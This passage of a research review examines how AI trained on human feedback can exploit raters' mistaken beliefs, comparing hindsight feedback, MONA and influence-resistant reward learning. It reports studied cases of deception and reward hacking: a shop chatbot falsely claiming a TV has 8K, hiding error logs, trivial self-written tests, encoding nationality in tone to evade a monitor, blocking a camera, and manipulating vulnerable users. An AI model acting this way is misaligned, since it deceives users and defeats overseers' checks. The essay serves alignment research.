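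How people score also depends on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the rules and points of a delivery game and asked them to choose between routes. Showing participants each route's partial return, or its regret, made their choices fit that score better. Training people to use one of the scores had the same effect in groups of ten. When other participants moved to a new game after training, those who had learned partial return still followed it more closely, but those who had learned regret did not, perhaps because they were tired.

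Designers might therefore be able to train judges to score by bootstrapped return, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave this to future work. Their participants also knew the rules and pursued goals the researchers had set, so the experiments provide little evidence about people with false beliefs or about what people value.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, come closer by changing what people believed. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster and a more cautious way to drive the same route. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015).

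The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many of the others failed attention checks, and it included only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result fits the idea that people's forecasts affect their choices. Someone who prefers slow driving because she thinks this car is likely to crash doesn't necessarily value caution more than anyone else, but an algorithm that assumes partial return would infer that she does.

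Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges how the system really behaves before asking for their preferences, instead of correcting for their mistaken beliefs afterwards. Their simulations mostly support this. When a robot near a cliff moved at random half the time, training on the choices of a simulated judge who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a judge who thought the robot never moved at random. But when the robot moved at random a tenth of the time, training on the mistaken judge's choices gave the better score (3.1 against 1.5).

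Newer methods also rely on judges understanding the situation. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret that requires weaker assumptions than regret, but it still assumes that the judge knows how the world will respond to the behaviour she is evaluating.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on real moral judgements. The people in these studies compared delivery routes and driving styles, and the judges with false beliefs in Marklund and Van Roy's experiment were simulated. A moral test would be harder because researchers wouldn't set the judges' goals, so they couldn't check the learned reward function against those goals. They could check its predictions instead. In the doctor's case, researchers could use an algorithm to learn each judge's rewards and forecasts from choices between stories that stop at different points. They could then convince the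 judges that the treatment works nine times in ten, and test whether the learned rewards, combined with the new probability, predict the judges' new verdicts.

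## Asking for feedback before or after the outcomes are shown

Marklund and Van Roy's algorithm treats a judge's forecast as something she already has, which it can estimate and then discard. But many AI systems talk to the people who rate them, and can change what those people expect. Suppose an assistant recommends that the doctor tell the brother, and the observer rates this advice. The treatment works half the time. If the assistant reports this honestly, her rating is −0.5, but if it claims that the treatment works nine times in ten, her rating is +1.5. The assistant gains 2 points by overstating the treatment's success rate, though the brother's chances are the same in both cases. Training on such ratings rewards this kind of overstatement, even if every rater is honest and careful.

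The observer is giving foresight feedback, a rating made before she sees the results. If she waited until the brother had recovered or died, she would be giving hindsight feedback, and the false claim would no longer help the assistant. Some researchers think it is safer for raters to see the outcomes before they judge, while others think it is safer to train systems without ever rewarding them for outcomes.

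### Raters who see only part of the work

An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), studied a closely related problem, in which raters can't see everything a system has done. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the raters read a log of its work. The assistant can hide error messages, so a failed installation can leave the same empty log as one it never attempted.

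Suppose raters score an installation the assistant never attempted as 0, a failed one as −5, and a failed one with a hidden error as −6. If they see an empty log and think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, they give a score of 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the score the assistant receives from −5 to −0.6, but lowers the score it would receive if the raters knew what happened from −5 to −6.

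Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system does this when it makes raters overestimate its results by more than the best policy does, and also looks better to them than that policy. They also describe overjustification, in which a system sacrifices some real value so that raters won't underestimate it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan what to do next. They prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is actually worse than the best policy, and the best policy looks worse to them, then the one that looks best must do at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the raters.

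Telling the algorithm what the raters believe helps only sometimes. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of four simulated cases. An algorithm that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. When an installation succeeds, raters see the same result whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors, so their choices can't show how much they would mind it hiding them.

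A more recent approach uses other AI models to do the checking. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to search the full record for deception, while another checks its accusations. This reduced deception in role-playing, search and shopping tasks. The method can work with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker's errors never make a false accusation score better than a true one. But even a complete record covers only what has happened so far, and the observer's mistake is about what will happen to the brother.

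### A shop with hidden features

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address mistakes about the future. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. The method rests on a distinction between two estimates of how well things will go for a user after a conversation:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes about the world

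hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate simulator predicts about the world

Utility is the total worth of what happens afterward, judged by the user's own values. In both estimates, the user acts on what the assistant told her. A shopper who believes a false claim about a television buys it either way, but the television has the promised feature only in the foresight estimate.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. A customer had to choose between three products, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, rated the service and simulated the outcomes, while smaller models were trained to play the chatbot. In each of 10,000 training comparisons, the simulated customer dealt with two shops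 and picked the one with the better service. With immediate feedback, the customer picked right after the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the purchase met their requirement.

The researchers calculated true utility as follows:

- buying nothing scores 0
- buying an unsuitable product scores −1
- buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

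One customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unknown. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, and she bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

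As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final averages for one of the small models, Llama-2-7b, under two common training methods. PPO first trains a reward model, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
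| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, because every other result scores 0 or more. Hindsight made the chatbot much more useful, although a utility of 0.18 is still far from the maximum of 1. Satisfaction fell by more than half a point on this scale, though Liang and colleagues describe it as still high. The pattern was similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

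Partial hindsight shows customers only how the product they bought turned out, so a chatbot can still get good feedback while hiding a better deal. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which A had for $950 and B for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A, and she bought it. Because she overpaid, her purchase scored 0.81 for utility instead of 1, but partial hindsight would have shown her only that A met her requirement. With full hindsight, which also reveals the facts about the other products, satisfaction matched utility more closely.

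Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping cases. Each person dealt with one chatbot, decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, and rated it again after buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable:

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
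| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The experiment is good evidence that people fail to notice this kind of deception, but it does not show much about what participants themselves valued, because the chatbots' replies were prepared in advance and the researchers told people what to look for. The training also used an AI model's ratings, though in a separate check that model picked the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten cases.

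Training in the shop also affected how a chatbot did on general tests. The Llama-3-8b model averaged 44% on a set of tests for made-up information before this training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight. On another test, which measures how well models recognise made-up answers to questions, the scores were 57%, 50% and 58% in the same order. Immediate feedback about shopping seems to have made the model slightly worse at telling true information from made-up information outside the shop. The benefit of hindsight over no extra training varied from test to test and was sometimes tiny.

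### Does the simulator have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when the simulator makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user. In the doctor's case, if the doctor tells the brother and the treatment works, the result is worth 5 − 1 − 2 = +2 to the observer, and if it fails, −3. An accurate simulator shows success half the time, so the observer's ratings average −0.5 whatever the assistant claims. A simulator that shows success 60% of the time gives an average of 0. That average is too high, but it is also the same whatever the assistant claims, so the assistant still gains nothing by lying.

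If the simulator is given the conversation and bases its predictions on the assistant's claim that the treatment works nine times in ten, it shows success 90% of the time. The ratings then average +1.5, and lying is rewarded again. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions when it predicts the facts. The user's decision can still depend on the conversation, since bad advice does harm by changing what people do.

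To test a weaker simulator, the researchers replaced the large model with the small model they were training as the chatbot. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

But independence removes only the reward for misleading the user. If the simulator shows success 70% of the time when the true figure is 50%, telling the brother scores an average of +0.5, so the system learns to recommend it, although the observer would reject it if she knew the true figure. Training can also steer a system towards actions that the simulator makes look better than they are. The shop was an easy test in this respect, because the simulator mostly had to report whether a product met a stated requirement, which is much easier than predicting how a diagnosis will affect a family.

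Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes how to train systems to predict the already known results of past events, while hiding any information that appeared after the prediction date. This works for events with a clear result, but it can't show what would have happened if the doctor had kept quiet.

### Rewarding steps that look sensible

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose almost the opposite design. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards in a way its designers would not want, and particularly tricks that take several steps. An early step might disable a safeguard, for example, so that a later one can exploit its absence. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It rewards each step separately:

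reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA doesn't pass later rewards back to the steps that led to them. A system trained this way has no incentive to prepare a trick that will be rewarded later, even one the overseer would never have spotted. It can plan for the long term only through steps that the overseer already thinks are useful.

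In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned rewards for writing valid tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. Under MONA, it earned lower rewards during training but wrote better code.

In the second, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision marked as correct, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably,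 but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left over. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third was a simple computer game in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but a system that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. The system learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the system sometimes had to plan a few steps ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning distance at which it avoided cheating.

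The researchers then returned to the loans and made approval depend on results. A fixed copy of the model made each decision, and they rewarded each summary according to how that decision turned out. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, although it was still being trained one step at a time.

MONA depends heavily on having a good overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the published data from a version of the camera game and confirmed that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while training with MONA never did. He then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best system trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter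 than the originals, so the system may not have had enough time to learn.

### When each design is safer

The shop and the loans call for opposite remedies because outcomes are a good basis for feedback in the shop but not in the loans. A customer who learns that her television lacks 8K resolution has learned what she wanted to know. In the loan data, decisions marked as correct often discriminated by nationality, so rewarding good results rewarded the discrimination the designers were trying to prevent, and more hindsight would have made the model worse.

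MONA would not have prevented the deception in the shop example either, because a false claim about a television takes only one step, and an overseer who believes it will approve. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't cure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that it leaves an incentive to make the overseer expect good results. They discuss RLHS and argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use foresight feedback and prevent single-step deception in other ways. This approach depends on those other ways working, and the shop example shows how badly foresight feedback can fail without them.

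Hindsight therefore seems safer when results arrive soon, people can recognise a good one, and the system can't interfere with how they find out, as with much everyday advice. MONA seems safer when a system takes many actions, could tamper with the evidence of its success, and works under an overseer who understands each step. However, a system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues also judged that the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need MONA and that better monitoring was the more sensible precaution.

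Simulated outcomes fall between the two designs. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the overseer's approval by safety, and the two that use a simulator come fourth and fifth. They warn that a system might influence whoever makes the simulated decisions. The chatbot that mentioned only one dishwasher influenced its simulated customer in a similar way.

### What raters can learn from an outcome

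A rater who sees only one result may blame the adviser for bad luck, which is outcome bias. Averaging her ratings over many simulations removes the effect of luck, but only if she scores each result at what it is worth to her. Suppose the treatment works 70% of the time, and telling the brother is worth +2 to her when it works and −3 when it fails. Telling him is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5 on average. If disappointment makes her rate each failure 2 points lower, the average becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, and the system learns to recommend silence even though her own values favor telling him.

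A simulator could reduce this bias by showing her a success and a failure together, along with how often each occurs. When Kneer and Machery showed people both the lucky and the unlucky mother, most judged their behaviour equally wrong. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out a related problem in training AI systems, where feedback based only on results leaves out what the system expected when it acted. A lucky guess can therefore be rewarded as much as a well-founded choice. Recording the system's expectation before it acts would let designers tell the two apart.

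Raters also have to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the unseen future can change a comparison. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the one before. If raters see ten steps beyond the conversation, the steps they don't see could change the gap between two options by up to about 3.1, out of a possible 10, compared with only about 0.05 if they see fifty. The proof doesn't help if the simulator leaves out an important effect, or if the worst effects take decades to appear and should count as much as immediate ones.

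Seeing only a little of what follows an action can even be worse than seeing none of it. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher* (2026), AI judges rated 2,849 actions by systems carrying out multi-step tasks. One system had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but first put it away cold. When the judge saw only the immediate result of each action, it scored this mistake 0.90 and opening the microwave, a necessary step, 0.18. After it saw the whole task, its score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76.

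Some effects are spread too widely to appear in any single case. A simulation of one family would show the brother's recovery but leave out any loss of trust among other patients. A system trained on ratings of such simulations would learn to undervalue confidentiality, even if the raters care about confidentiality because it protects that trust.

There is little evidence from real use. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate 71 of their own conversations with chatbots and rate them again about two days later. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. But the drop in trust only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and several other ratings the researchers tested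 did not. Emails on a similar topic triggered the second rating, so participants had not always seen consequences by then. Most of the conversations were about homework.

None of these experiments asked people for a moral judgement. The customers in the shop had one fixed requirement, and a fact could settle whether a product met it. In the doctor's case, a recovery shows that the treatment worked, but not how much the broken confidence mattered. A rater who watches the brother recover may stop thinking about the patient, and her approval would then rise by more than the new fact justifies. Designers could check for this by telling her only the odds and asking her to rate the same decision. If she believes those odds and they match the simulations, better knowledge of how often the treatment works can't explain any consistent difference between that rating and the average of her hindsight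 ratings.

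## When the learner can change the judge

An assistant that overstates how well a treatment works earns a higher rating and leaves the rater with a false belief. If the assistant keeps learning from her, that belief will affect her later ratings too. Giving her the correct figure also changes her later ratings, but for the better. Designers who want to stop a system from manipulating its raters therefore have to decide what to do about changes that improve the raters' judgment.

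### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions, based on everything the system has done and observed. Because these probabilities depend partly on the system's own actions, it may be able to act in ways that lead it to learn a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

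Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Suppose the child wants the highest score and knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child will ask the mother and learn nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask already determined the career.

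A learning process is riggable if the system can change the expected reward function by acting differently. To check, we average the reward functions the system might learn, weighted by their probability under a given policy. If the average is the same for every policy, the process is unriggable.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system cannot alter, and its actions only help it find out what those facts are:

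P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The sum runs over all the ways the world might be. Whether the child's process meets either condition depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
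| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

If the parents answer independently, the child can't favour banking, but whenever the parents disagree, the career still depends on which parent the child asks. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already fixed.

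Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess as white or black, depending on a coin flip, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins. Either choice gives the same expected reward function, because each colour still has an even chance of being rewarded. But the program will switch and then lose on purpose, because that is much easier than winning.

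The researchers also prove a partial converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, and so leads to the same best behaviour. However, the counterpart can involve odd goals. If the parents answer independently, it assigns the child a goal of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in the world where both would say banker, and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor in a world where they disagree. The theorem doesn't show that the original process was learning what its designers intended.

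Riggable processes can also make a system waste reward. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1, even though asking her is worse by both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process would cause this kind of waste under some relabelling of its reward functions.

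In simulations, a robot on a small grid could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step cost 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct. When the robot already knew she would say banker, it still walked over to ask her, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. When it knew both parents would say doctor, it avoided them. Until it asked, it gave each career a weight of one half, so the money seemed worth 5. It took the money and scored −0.1 by the correct reward function, when it could have scored 0.9. An assistant trained in a similar way might avoid asking its users about any practice it expects them to condemn.

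### Fixing the answer in advance

Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix this by making the system aim at an answer it can't affect. Suppose we tell it to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope an hour from now. It can then write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if we instead told it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if we had never switched it on. They show that this method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

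In the doctor's case, the assistant would aim at the verdict the observer would have given if the assistant had never spoken to her. It could no longer gain by exaggerating the treatment's success. But if she wrongly believes that the treatment works half the time, that verdict reflects her mistake, and correcting her would not change it.

Designers could instead aim at the verdict she would give if she knew the true success rate. The assistant can't alter that hypothetical verdict either, so the process would still be uninfluenceable, and telling her the rate would be one way to find the verdict out. Either version requires designers to specify the hypothetical situation precisely and work out what she would say in it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, designers therefore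 have to settle a lot in advance and give up some freedom to correct the system later.

### Earlier or later values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's views should count when those views change. In their model, a system's action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can be used to score any event, including those that occur while she is in another state.

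They compare eight standards for choosing among these reward functions. Four of the main ones are to score everything by the person's initial view, to score each moment by the view she holds at that moment, to score everything by her final view, and to act only when all the views agree. The last permits a policy only if, under every view she could reach, it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing.

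Suppose an assistant talks to a woman about her dinners for the next ten evenings. She rates a vegetarian dinner 1, and she rates a meat dinner by this formula:

rating = pleasure − (weight she gives to animal suffering × suffering she expects)

She gets 3 units of pleasure from a meat dinner. She gives suffering a weight of 1 and thinks the dinner causes 1 unit of it, so she rates the meal 3 − 1 × 1 = 2 and eats meat. If the assistant accurately told her how the farms treat the animals, she would raise her estimate of the suffering to 5 units. Her values would stay the same, but her rating would drop to 3 − 1 × 5 = −2, and she would switch to vegetarian dinners.

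Now suppose she has heard the facts and eats vegetarian dinners. A flattering assistant could tell her that someone so kind has no reason to feel guilty about anything she eats. This gives her no new facts, but it lowers the weight she gives to suffering from 1 to 0. Her rating of a meat dinner rises to 3, and she goes back to eating meat.

| What the assistant does | Her ten dinners | Score by her view before the conversation | Score by her view after it |
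|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about the farms | Meat | 20 | −20 |
| Gives accurate information | Vegetarian | 10 | 10 |
| Does not flatter her | Vegetarian | 10 | 10 |
| Flatters her | Meat | −20 | 30 |

In the rows where no conversation takes place, the last column shows how she would have scored the dinners if it had. The four standards then give these results:

| Standard | Accurate information | Flattery |
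|---|---|---|
| Initial view | Rejected (10 against 20) | Rejected (−20 against 10) |
| View at each moment | Rejected (10 against 20) | Recommended (30 against 10) |
| Final view | Rejected (10 against 20) | Recommended (30 against 10) |
| Agreement of both views | Rejected | Rejected |

None of the four standards recommends telling her about the farms, and two of them, the momentary and final standards, recommend flattering her. This result depends partly on her ratings. If she came to enjoy vegetarian dinners more after hearing the facts, and rated them 3, those two standards would recommend informing her. But they would do so because she ended up more satisfied, which is also why they recommend flattery.

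The initial standard protects her from flattery only if designers record her view at the right time. If they had recorded it before she heard about the farms, ten meat dinners would score 20 and ten vegetarian ones 10, so the best choice under the standard would be to flatter her back to her old habits. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The standard can also push people away from the view it uses. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored everything by his initial view would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

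The momentary and final standards agree about the dinners because the conversation comes before the first meal. They can differ when the influence itself is unwelcome. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories and rates this −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he rates it +100. Suppose he rates being left alone +10 at each step. The momentary standard then favours converting him if there are at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the 30 from leaving him alone. The final standard favours converting him even if there is only one step, because it rates the first exposure at the converted Bob's +100 instead of his original −100.

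Common training methods resemble these standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each moment by the user's current view. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final standard, because judges rate an answer after it has affected them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

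Requiring agreement between views is the safest of the four standards, but it is very restrictive. The assistant could suggest a tastier vegetarian recipe to a woman who already eats vegetarian food, since she would welcome it under both views, but it could not tell a contented meat-eater anything that would put her off meat. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

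Another of the eight standards scores events by the views the person would have held without the system. Suppose the woman had a chance p of finding out about the farms by herself before the first dinner. A meat dinner then scores 2 − 4p on average and a vegetarian one scores 1, so the standard recommends informing her if p is above one in four. This is more permissive than using her initial view, but the case for telling her now depends on how likely she was to find out anyway, so people with the least access to the facts would have the weakest claim to hear them.

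Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait works immediately, so a short-sighted system could still use it, while one that looked further ahead might avoid it because it erodes users' trust. But Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system scored by a person's views at each moment will always have an incentive to change her if it looks far enough ahead and she would be easier to satisfy afterwards.

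### Facts, flattery and the route to a verdict

Most of these standards fail in the farm example because they treat a corrected belief like any other change of view. Carroll and colleagues' model lets designers treat corrected beliefs differently, for example by scoring everything as the person would if her beliefs were correct. With the suffering fixed at 5 and the woman's original weight of 1, ten meat dinners score −20 and ten vegetarian ones score 10, so the assistant should inform her.

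The judge in the flattery case already has correct beliefs, so correcting them doesn't settle the case. Her weight on suffering is 1 before the conversation and 0 after it, and designers still have to choose which one counts. They can't justify choosing the earlier weight from the numbers alone, because the numbers would be the same if she had lowered the weight after months of careful thought rather than in response to flattery.

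Judging only by results can also justify flattery. Suppose the assistant had never mentioned the farms and had got her to give up meat by telling her that sensitive people like her don't eat it. By her informed view, the ten vegetarian dinners would still score 10 against −20, so the flattery would count as a success.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with an example that has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but no formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can give both answers. The right answer seems to depend on how the person came to change their mind. Their model can't directly represent a preference about that, although Carroll and colleagues suggest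 extending it so that a reward function can score the change from one view to another.

They doubt that any definitive standard exists for people whose preferences change, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one. A teacher can change a student's mind without a theory of whether the student's earlier or later views should count, but she needs to know whether she is teaching or flattering. An AI system would have to measure that difference somehow.

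### What researchers would have to measure

To apply these definitions to the woman and her dinners, researchers would need to know what she would have thought without the assistant, since Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from that. They would also need her ratings of both kinds of dinner under each view, including meals she would eat only after changing her mind. To tell information from flattery, they would need to measure her beliefs about the farms separately from how much weight she gives to suffering. To add her ratings from before and after she changed her mind, they would have to assume that a point on the scale means the same to her at both times.

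No one can observe the same person both with and without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning from many people instead, and assuming that anyone in the same cognitive state has the same reward function and changes in the same way. That is a strong assumption about moral views, and researchers would first have to identify who is in the same state. Surveying the woman's initial view might also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

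Experiments with comparison groups come closest to measuring influence in this sense. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to have either personal or impersonal conversations with an AI system every day for a month. The share who preferred to discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group and from 83.1% to 81.6% in the impersonal group. The drop was about 9 points larger in the personal group, which is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the personal conversations. Because both groups used the system, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having an assistant at all. It also doesn't show whether people had discovered that the system was helpful or had merely grown attached to it.

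*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) went further by varying how strongly a system sought a relationship with its users and tracking their preferences over 20 daily sessions. This design can show how views change with the strength and length of exposure, whereas Carroll and colleagues take those changes as given in their model. Neither experiment was about moral views. Teng and colleagues measured moral ratings before and after a conversation, but not the beliefs behind them.

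*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate beliefs from values in real use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In its example of the distinction, a person is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or distort her value judgement by pressuring her into caring less about it. The study found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

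However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand. They assessed value judgements by looking for users who handed moral decisions over to the chatbot, which is not the same as a change in what those users care about. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk also received more approving ratings than usual. We would expect this if people reward influence, but they note that some users may just want to defer to the chatbot.

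Other researchers assess the assistant's behaviour instead of the user's views. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants separately on whether they correct false statements and whether they manipulate values. An assistant loses 10 points for repeating a user's false claim as fact, and 5 for directly pressing her to abandon a value. This requires no baseline, but the boundary between correction and manipulation is hard to draw. The test also deducts 3 points for steering a user away from a stated value with unsolicited counterarguments. If the woman had said she values traditional meat dishes, an assistant that brought up the farms unasked might lose points for manipulation.

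Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from a baseline. Such a limit could catch a system that transforms its users in a week. But accurate information changed the woman's rating of a meat dinner by 4 points and flattery changed it by 5, so a limit on the size of the change alone would hardly distinguish the two.

Users' opinions of the assistant are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants gave similar ratings to neutral and manipulative systems. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that an AI system changed people's behaviour without detectably changing what they thought of it. The 1,000 participants in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found assistants more trustworthy and more persuasive when the assistants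 shared their opinions, which would give a flattering assistant an advantage.

Researchers could also ask the woman afterwards whether she stands by her change of mind, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an AI system might influence what its users count as manipulation. They would therefore do better to also ask her before the conversations which kinds of persuasion she would accept, when she wouldn't yet know where they would lead her.

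## What a fully informed judge would approve

People who say in advance which kinds of persuasion they would accept can still be wrong about the facts. A natural remedy is to aim for the verdict a person would give if she understood all the relevant consequences. Philosophers proposed versions of this idea long before anyone trained a machine on ratings, but they disagree about who the informed judge is, how much she knows and what she judges.

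### Three versions of the informed judge

Roderick Firth gave the idea its classic form in 1952. On his analysis, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly. She has no personal stake in the matter and no special attachment to anyone involved, her reactions are consistent, and she is otherwise a normal human being. Firth did not require moral knowledge because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right.

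The word "any" makes Firth's definition demanding, because it gives an answer only where all ideal observers would agree. If two ideal observers could react differently to the doctor's decision, it would not be true that every ideal observer would approve of it, or that every one would disapprove. In the fairness game, people who knew both players' gifts still applied different standards, which is some reason to doubt that ideal observers would always agree.

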